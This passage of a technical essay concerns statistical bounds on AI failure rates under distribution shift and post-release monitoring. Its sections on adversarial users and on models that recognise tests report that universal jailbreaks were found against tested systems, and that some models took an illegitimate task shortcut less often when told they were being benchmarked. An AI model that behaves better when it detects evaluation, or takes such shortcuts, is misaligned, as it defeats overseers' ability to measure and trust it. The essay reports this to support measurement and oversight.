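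Samples from both P and Q don't guarantee a useful upper bound on the TV distance between them either. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) prove a limit on any method that computes an upper confidence bound from such samples and is valid for every pair of distributions. If no single case has positive probability under both P and Q, the method must return the useless bound of 1 with probability at least the stated confidence. This holds at every sample size, even if P and Q are identical.

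We can't estimate the distance between two distributions from samples that have no case in common, because such samples could come from identical continuous distributions or from distributions that never overlap. Samples of long prompts are almost like this, since long prompts rarely recur. If the cases come from a finite list of K possibilities, estimating the distance takes samples nearly as large as K, and the number of possible prompts is astronomical.

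Lower bounds on the TV distance between P and Q are much easier to get. If Swahili makes up 10% of test prompts and 25% of a large sample of real prompts, that distance is at least about 0.15. A developer can use such a comparison to show that P and Q differ, but not that they are close.

Hore and Barber propose measuring the distance after adding the same random noise to both distributions, which makes a useful upper bound possible. This blurred distance is never larger than the original, and a small value doesn't limit how far the failure rate can move, because the failures might depend on details that the noise removes.

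Importance weights for individual prompts are just as hard to obtain. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends its guarantee to shifted distributions by assuming that the weight function is given, whereas a bound on the worst group doesn't need any weights.

### A worst-group bound covers every mix

Suppose that group g makes up a share q_g of deployment traffic and that the cases within each group still come from the same distribution as in the test. Each group then keeps its failure rate R_g. Since the shares add up to 1,

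R_Q = Σ q_g R_g ≤ Σ q_g × max R_g = max R_g.

The failure rate is highest when all traffic comes from the worst group, so a limit that covers every mix can't be lower than that group's failure rate. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this result to train models that do well under any mix of known groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same idea to medical data, where each group is a combination of tests that doctors order, and how often each combination occurs may change with clinical practice.

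The chatbot's 1.05% bound on its worst language therefore holds even if the mix of languages changes daily. The three general limits are looser here. If all traffic moved into one language, the largest weight would be 10, the TV distance would be 0.9 and the KL divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Starting from the overall bound of 0.20%, these allow failure rates of 2%, about 90% and about 48%, respectively.

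This guarantee doesn't cover changes within a language. If no prompt becomes more than twice as likely within its language as it was in the test, the bound doubles to 2.1%. The developer can also define smaller groups, such as each topic in each language, and bound the failure rate for each one. A rise in Swahili medical questions would then change only the mix of groups, which the guarantee covers, but testing so many groups takes far more prompts.

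It also does not cover an eleventh language. The chatbot might fail on every prompt in a language that nobody tested, so if 2% of traffic came from one, the overall bound would be 0.98 × 1.05% + 2%, or about 3.0%.

### An audit with unseen groups

In a June 2026 audit, Zhou and Wang tested what happens to certified thresholds when new groups appear. The audit covers detectors of faulty machine sounds and of AI-generated images. A detector accepts an input if its risk score is below a threshold, and a certified threshold is meant to keep the error rate among accepted inputs within a limit. At 90% confidence, that error rate may exceed the limit in up to 10% of trials.

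The first experiments used simulated data with no shift, with 200 calibration cases and 100 trials per setting. One rule took the largest threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit, with no allowance for sampling error. At a 5% limit, the error rate on the inputs it accepted, measured on 5,000 fresh cases, exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. For three certified rules, based on the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 2,700 runs. At the 5% limit this was easy, because these rules accepted fewer than 1% of inputs on average. The result is more impressive at a 10% limit with errors on 10% of all inputs, where Clopper–Pearson accepted 55% of inputs and its error rate still never exceeded the limit.

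Next, they simulated six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. In the random version, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and the test data. In the grouped version, the detector was calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table shows how often Clopper–Pearson thresholds exceeded the limit in 100 trials. The last column shows results for the more cautious rule described earlier, which uses the strictest group threshold everywhere.

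| Limit | All groups in both samples | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

With the betting bound, the overrun rate on unseen groups ranged from 9% to 29%. It was far above the permitted 10% at the 10% and 20% limits, but the results at the 5% limit are consistent with an error level of 10%. Zhou and Wang therefore overstate the result when they describe the whole range, which they give as 9% to 30%, as far above 10%.

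The real data showed a similar but less consistent pattern. For faulty machines, the failure rate under Clopper–Pearson thresholds exceeded a 40% limit in at most 2% of random splits. On unseen types of machine, it did so in 18% to 26% of trials with three of the four scoring methods. For AI-generated images, the overrun rate on unseen generators reached only 6%, within the permitted 10%.

One or a few hard groups caused most of the overruns. In one set of machine-sound trials, thresholds exceeded the limit 63% of the time when valves were among the unseen machines and never otherwise. With images and a 20% limit, there were no overruns when the unseen generators included at most one of the three hardest. With two of them, thresholds exceeded the limit in 21% of trials, and with all three they always did. (Only one in 35 ways of choosing three generators out of seven includes all three, so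 that last result probably rests on very few trials.)

The cautious rule brought overruns back within the permitted level, but it accepted far fewer inputs. The share accepted fell from 62% to 2% at the 10% limit and from 90% to 28% at the 20% limit. The rule worked here because the strictest threshold happened to be strict enough, but it has no formal guarantee for unseen groups, since a new group can be harder than any in the calibration data.

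### Users who search for failures

Some users look for prompts that make a model misbehave. The distribution of their prompts depends on the model, because they keep changing a prompt until it works and then share it. If a chatbot fails on 0.2% of random prompts, even a user searching at random would find a failure about once in 500 tries, and a skilled attacker needs fewer.

If attackers send a known maximum share of the traffic and everyone else's prompts follow P, the total variation limit applies. If attackers send 1% of prompts, the chatbot's overall failure rate is at most about 1.2%. If they succeed half the time, the overall rate could still be only 0.7%, which is within a 1% limit even though a single success on the most dangerous requests may do serious harm.

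Attackers have so far got past most defences, though doing so is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models.

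In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably break the safeguards of four leading models. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is evidence about the attacks FAR.AI tried, but a cheaper method might still exist.

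More random test prompts don't solve this problem, because attack prompts can be so rare under P that even three million random prompts contain none, even though attackers send only those prompts. Testers can sample attacks as a separate group, but the bound then covers only the attack methods and level of effort in that sample. Attackers also invent new methods after release.

### Models that recognise a test

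A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The system stays frozen, but the test cases contain cues that real cases lack. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of prompts that look like a test and on 5% of all others. If every test prompt looks like a test, a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0.01%.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

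These scores imply that the evaluations were far from real use. If the total variation distance between two distributions is t, no method can tell them apart with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so a score of 0.89 requires a distance of at least 0.53. For that collection of transcripts, sampling error aside, the total variation limit would allow the failure rate to rise by more than 50 percentage points. The real transcripts came from public sources, so the evaluations could be closer to or farther from any one company's traffic.

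Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. Other evidence is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did *worse* in safety evaluations of AI agents than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong.
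- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. When the prompt added that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" from the model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers.

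According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Nobody can correct the measured failure rate without knowing both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

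Testers can remove some of the cues by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. This makes the test more like real use, which adding more artificial prompts can't do. But a bound from replayed conversations still depends on the assumption that the model responds to them as it would to live ones, and the failure count alone can't confirm that.

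## Can the guarantee be repaired or renewed after release?

Before release, a developer can only assume a limit on how far users' prompts will differ from the test prompts. After release, the developer has the users' prompts, but at first nobody has labelled them by whether the system's answers were harmful. The developer can use these unlabelled prompts to repair the old bound if they accept one more assumption. Once prompts are labelled, the developer can drop the old bound and measure the deployed system directly.

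### Reweighting the old test

The extra assumption is covariate shift, which here means that the mix of cases changes but each case is as likely to fail as before. A rise in medical questions fits this assumption, but the withdrawal of a medicine doesn't, because it can make a previously correct answer wrong.

Under covariate shift, the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) depends only on the prompt, so the developer can estimate it without labels. If no weight exceeds B, the developer can then use rejection sampling, keeping each labelled test case with probability w(x)/B. The remaining cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution Q, so Clopper–Pearson applies to them as usual.

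The drawback is a much smaller sample. The weights average 1 over the test distribution, so about n/B of the n cases remain. With B = 10, a test of 3,000 labelled prompts shrinks to about 300. If none of the 3,000 failed, the 95% bound rises from 0.10% to 0.99%.

Importance weighting keeps all 3,000 cases and multiplies each loss by its weight. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to Learn then Test and proves that a valid p-value for the average weighted loss under P is also valid for the ordinary failure rate under Q. Weighted losses can be as large as B, so the method divides each one by B, compares the average with α/B, and uses a betting p-value.

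The same method can limit the failure rate among answered prompts if the developer gives every declined prompt a loss of α before weighting. Declined prompts then can't push the average loss across α, so the average exceeds α only if the failure rate among answered prompts does.

After a test with no failures, neither rejection sampling nor weighting improves on the simple limit R_Q ≤ B × R_P. For 3,000 cases without a failure, that limit is 10 × 0.10% = 1.0%, and rejection sampling gives about the same result. Weighting doesn't help because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

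Weights become useful when some cases fail. For the chatbot's six failures in 6,000 prompts, the simple limit with B = 10 was 2.0%. If the six failing prompts are half as common in deployment as in the test, each has a rescaled loss of 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on R_Q is about 0.7%. If they are five times as common, the bound is about 1.5%.

### Fraud detection and image labels

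Almeida and colleagues first tested their method on the Bank Account Fraud dataset. They divided it into three groups by clients' credit risk, using a procedure that guarantees covariate shift. Each group in turn served as the deployment data, and the other two supplied the labelled data. The requirement was 95% confidence that a detector would flag at most 5% of legitimate transactions.

They repeated the calibration 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the false-alarm rates, which should be at most 5%. Without weights, this percentile was about 10% for high-risk clients, while the detector was needlessly cautious for the other two groups. With importance weighting or rejection sampling, the limit held except in the medium-risk group, where the percentile was about a quarter of a percentage point too high, probably because of errors in the estimated weights. The detector consistently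 missed less fraud with importance weighting than with rejection sampling.

The second test used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, including photographs, sketches and paintings. The labelled data mixed all six styles, while the deployment data contained only one. For each image, a classifier returned a set of possible labels, which was allowed to omit the correct label at most 10% of the time.

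Here the limit held for only two of the six styles, even with weights. For the other four, the weights brought the miss rate closer to the limit but not within it. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption didn't hold. They computed the weights from the classifier's scores, and images with similar scores can have different correct labels in different styles.

Importance weighting gave smaller label sets than rejection sampling, but larger violations. A method that wastes less data also has a smaller margin for error when an assumption is false.

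### Why estimated weights are the weak point

The proof assumes that the developer knows the weights and B exactly. In the fraud test, Almeida and colleagues estimated the weights from about 15,000 to 57,000 cases on each side and used the largest estimate as B. A type of case that is rare in the test but common in deployment can have a much larger weight than any in the sample.

For prompts, a developer would have to estimate weights for broad categories, which can miss important changes within a category. Suppose medical prompts make up 5% of the test and 10% of traffic, so their weight is 2. The chatbot fails on every question about children's doses and on no others. These questions were 1% of medical prompts in the test, so its failure rate was 0.05%, and reweighting predicts 0.10%. But if they now make up 10% of medical prompts, the true rate is 10% × 10% = 1%, ten times the prediction.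 The category weight was correct, so more data on how common medical prompts are would not reveal the error.

### What can be certified when the weights are unknown?

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who promises that a question-answering system will answer at least a share β of users' questions and that at most a share α of its answers will be wrong. The operator has n labelled test cases and m unlabelled questions from deployment. The procedure either certifies a confidence threshold or refuses.

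They prove that no valid procedure can succeed in general if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights. For any amount of data, there is a situation where some threshold meets both promises with a margin, yet the procedure refuses to certify one at least half the time. This holds even for lenient promises (at least half the questions answered, at most half the answers wrong). The proof covers only certifying both promises together. Certifying the error rate alone is easier, because a system can meet that promise by answering almost nothing.

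Despite this result, a system whose failure rate in the test was far below α/B can still pass by the simple limit, which doesn't require knowing the individual weights.

When the operator does know the weights, labelled and unlabelled data pay for different promises. Let s be the spare room, meaning the largest share of questions the system could answer within the error limit, minus the share β it has to answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, certification needs

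s ≥ (1/κ) × √(β/n) + √(β/m),

where κ measures how far the error rate on the hardest of those questions exceeds α. Labelled cases are needed to bound the errors. Unlabelled questions are enough to estimate the share answered, because that depends only on the system's confidence. Halving the spare room quadruples both requirements.

For practical use, Liu and colleagues divide the cases into cells before seeing any data, assume that the weight is constant within each cell, and add a margin for errors in the estimated weights. They audited the method on 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. It certified a threshold in 583 settings with known weights but in only 8 with estimated weights, and issued no false certificates in either case. A version that used the estimated weights without any margin issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and its error rate was significantly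 too high in 662.

In one setting, the method always succeeded with 16,384 cases when it was given the weights and with 1,048,576 when it estimated them. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this 64-fold gap overstates how many more cases estimation requires. Success also depends heavily on the number of cells, and ten languages alone would require ten. With 1,048,576 cases, the method succeeded every time with four cells, 72% of the time with eight, and never with sixteen.

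Liu and colleagues also changed the weights within cells so that error-prone cases became more common. The certificate then failed without warning, as in the example of children's doses.

On real data, they calibrated on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and deployed on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The system had to answer 60% of questions with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method refused to certify either model in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 each with Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels checked afterwards suggest that refusing was right, since the models could answer only about 5% and 21% of questions within the error limit. The version without a margin certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, although the actual error rate was 28%. The method can therefore refuse correctly, but it has not yet certified anything on real data.

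### An alarm for the deployed system

If people label a random sample of the deployed system's answers, the developer no longer needs weights or an assumption about what has changed. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compute a *lower* confidence bound on the failure rate after each labelled case and raise an alarm when this bound exceeds α.

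The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the developer checks after every case for years. An ordinary lower bound doesn't give this guarantee. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation of continuous checking, a bound based on the normal approximation soon exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

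The method does not raise an alarm for changes that do no harm. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones, with the alarm set for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to humans. In another experiment, a classifier's label sets lost significant accuracy only in the heaviest of three levels of fog.

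δ limits false alarms, but a harmful change can go undetected for a long time if there are few labels. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is still within the limit. To claim that, a developer needs a new *upper* bound from recent cases.

Later work extends this kind of monitoring. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) bases the alarm on betting. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* covers models that keep adapting to unlabelled data after release. The open-source library MAPIE includes the Podkopaev–Ramdas alarm, and its documentation refers users with few labels to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

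### How long does an alarm take?

Suppose the chatbot's limit is 1% and its failure rate jumps to 2% just as monitoring begins. A gambler bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%. Each failure doubles the gambler's wealth, and each pass multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, which takes about 830 labelled answers on average. If the rate jumps to 5% and the gambler bets on that rate, it takes about 90. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is shorter when the risk has risen further.

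Rare failures take much longer to detect. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 answers, and the true rate rises to one in 10,000. Each failure multiplies the wealth by about 10, so two failures close together are enough to raise an alarm, but this takes about 28,000 labelled answers on average. If people label 500 answers a day, the alarm comes after about 55 days. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, it will have failed about 550 times by then, compared with 55 times at the permitted rate.

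Both examples assume the change happens at the start. When the failure rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound applies to the average rate since monitoring began, so a long record of few failures delays the alarm. After 10,000 labelled answers with a failure rate of 0.1%, a jump to 2% would take another 9,000 labelled answers just to bring the average to 1%.

A solution is to start a new test at every labelled answer and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. With endless new tests, a false alarm will come eventually, so the guarantee becomes that the average time until the first one is at least 1/δ labelled answers. At δ = 5%, that is only 20. At δ = 1/100,000, it is 100,000, but detecting a jump from below 1% to 2% can then take about 3,000 labelled answers instead of 830.

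### Recalibrating with new labels

Labels from deployment can also show that a stricter or looser setting is appropriate. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) describes a system that recalibrates as labels arrive. One example is a filter that blocks a language model's answer if its risk score is too high.

The filter starts by blocking everything, which is safe. For each looser threshold, a gambler bets against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. The filter moves to a threshold only after the gamblers for that threshold and every stricter one have reached a wealth of 1/δ. Because loosening the filter never reduces the risk, the system needs no correction for the number of thresholds, just as risk-controlling prediction sets need none. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the filter ever uses is safe.

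People can label a random sample of the answers, choosing each answer with a probability q that depends on how suspicious it looks, and divide the loss of each labelled answer by its q. A failed answer that had a 5% chance of being labelled then counts 20 times, which makes up on average for the 19 in 20 similar answers that nobody checked. The system can also use a model's predictions of the loss. Bad predictions slow it down but don't invalidate the guarantee.

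In the experiments, this way of choosing which answers to label required fewer labels than simpler strategies, but the reduction is small when nothing fails. Suppose people label every flagged answer and 5% of the rest. With no failures, certifying a 1% limit takes about 6,000 answers, so people label about 300 unflagged ones, as many as in a direct test. The reduction is larger when failures occur and most are among the flagged answers, because each flagged failure counts only once.

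The guarantee assumes that deployment cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This distribution can differ from the original test distribution, but if it keeps changing, a threshold chosen using old labels may no longer be safe. A developer could use the alarm alongside the filter to look for such changes.

A system that learns from its own interactions changes its data with every update. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk within the limit with high probability at each round of updates. Their guarantee is asymptotic, and it requires a fallback policy that the developer already knows to be safe.

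### Methods that control only the long-run average

Another family of methods makes no assumptions about the data. After each case, the system tightens its threshold if the loss was high and relaxes it if the loss was low. Over a long period, the average loss ends up near the target even if an adversary chooses the cases.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, extend this approach to the tail of the loss distribution. Their system adjusts the threshold together with a running estimate of where the worst losses begin. After T cases, the CVaR of the losses so far is at most α + C/√T, for a constant C. They apply it to toxic language-model output and to investment portfolios.

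The constant can be large. For the worst 10% of losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the constants in the proof add up to about 32, so after 100,000 cases the guarantee still allows CVaR to exceed the target by about 0.1. The system must also receive the loss after every case, which in practice means an automatic score.

These methods help keep a service near its target, but they don't renew a release certificate. Their guarantee covers the average failure rate over the whole record, whereas a release rule limits the failure rate of the system users have now. For example, an average failure rate of 1% over 100,000 answers allows 1,000 failures in a row.

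### Obstacles to monitoring in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines a review of 87 papers with comments from three workshops on monitoring that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. The workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The paper catalogues opinions and published concerns, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is. Several of these problems directly affect the statistical methods.

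- **Access:** Labelling a random sample means reading users' conversations, which may infringe their privacy. Developers often can't see how other companies use their models, and so can't draw a random sample from all uses.
- **Labels:** Human reviewers may not keep up when a system spreads quickly to new users. The share of answers they label then falls, and more failures occur before an alarm.
- **Change:** Vendors release new features quickly, which can leave too little time to collect evidence about any one version.
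- **Standards:** Participants said that trusted guidelines are lacking, and that it is often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

The last complaint is the easiest to fix because the bounds already exist. Privacy and access problems are harder to fix because no formula can correct for a sample that leaves out certain users.

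### What a staged release adds

In a staged release, the developer first serves a small share of users and expands only if the results are good. The test cases are then real prompts, so the test matches deployment for that version and those users. The early users should be a random sample of the later ones, because volunteers may ask different questions and an early release in English gives no evidence about failures in Swahili.

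A small first stage also reduces the harm done before an alarm. The expected number of failures by then is roughly

failure rate × labelled answers needed / share of answers labelled.

Detecting a jump to a 2% failure rate takes about 830 labelled answers. At 500 labels a day, the alarm comes in under two days, whatever the size of the release. Before then, the chatbot fails about 3,300 times if it gives 100,000 answers a day, or about 33 times if it gives 1,000.

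A staged release makes the evidence more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. The developer still needs an upper bound before expanding the release. For the 1% limit, they could require at most three failures among 773 random answers in each language, as in a test before release. If they repeat the decision at several stages, they must divide δ among the stages or use a sequential test. For a limit of one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 labelled answers with no failures, which would take 600 days at 500 a day.

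For the most serious harms, even the few failures needed to trigger an alarm may be too many. The developer can stop the system at the first confirmed failure, but will then often stop a system that is within its limit. About a quarter of systems that fail at a permitted rate of one in 100,000 would have a failure within their first 28,000 labelled answers. If people label only 0.5% of answers, other failures will usually have happened before the first one they find.
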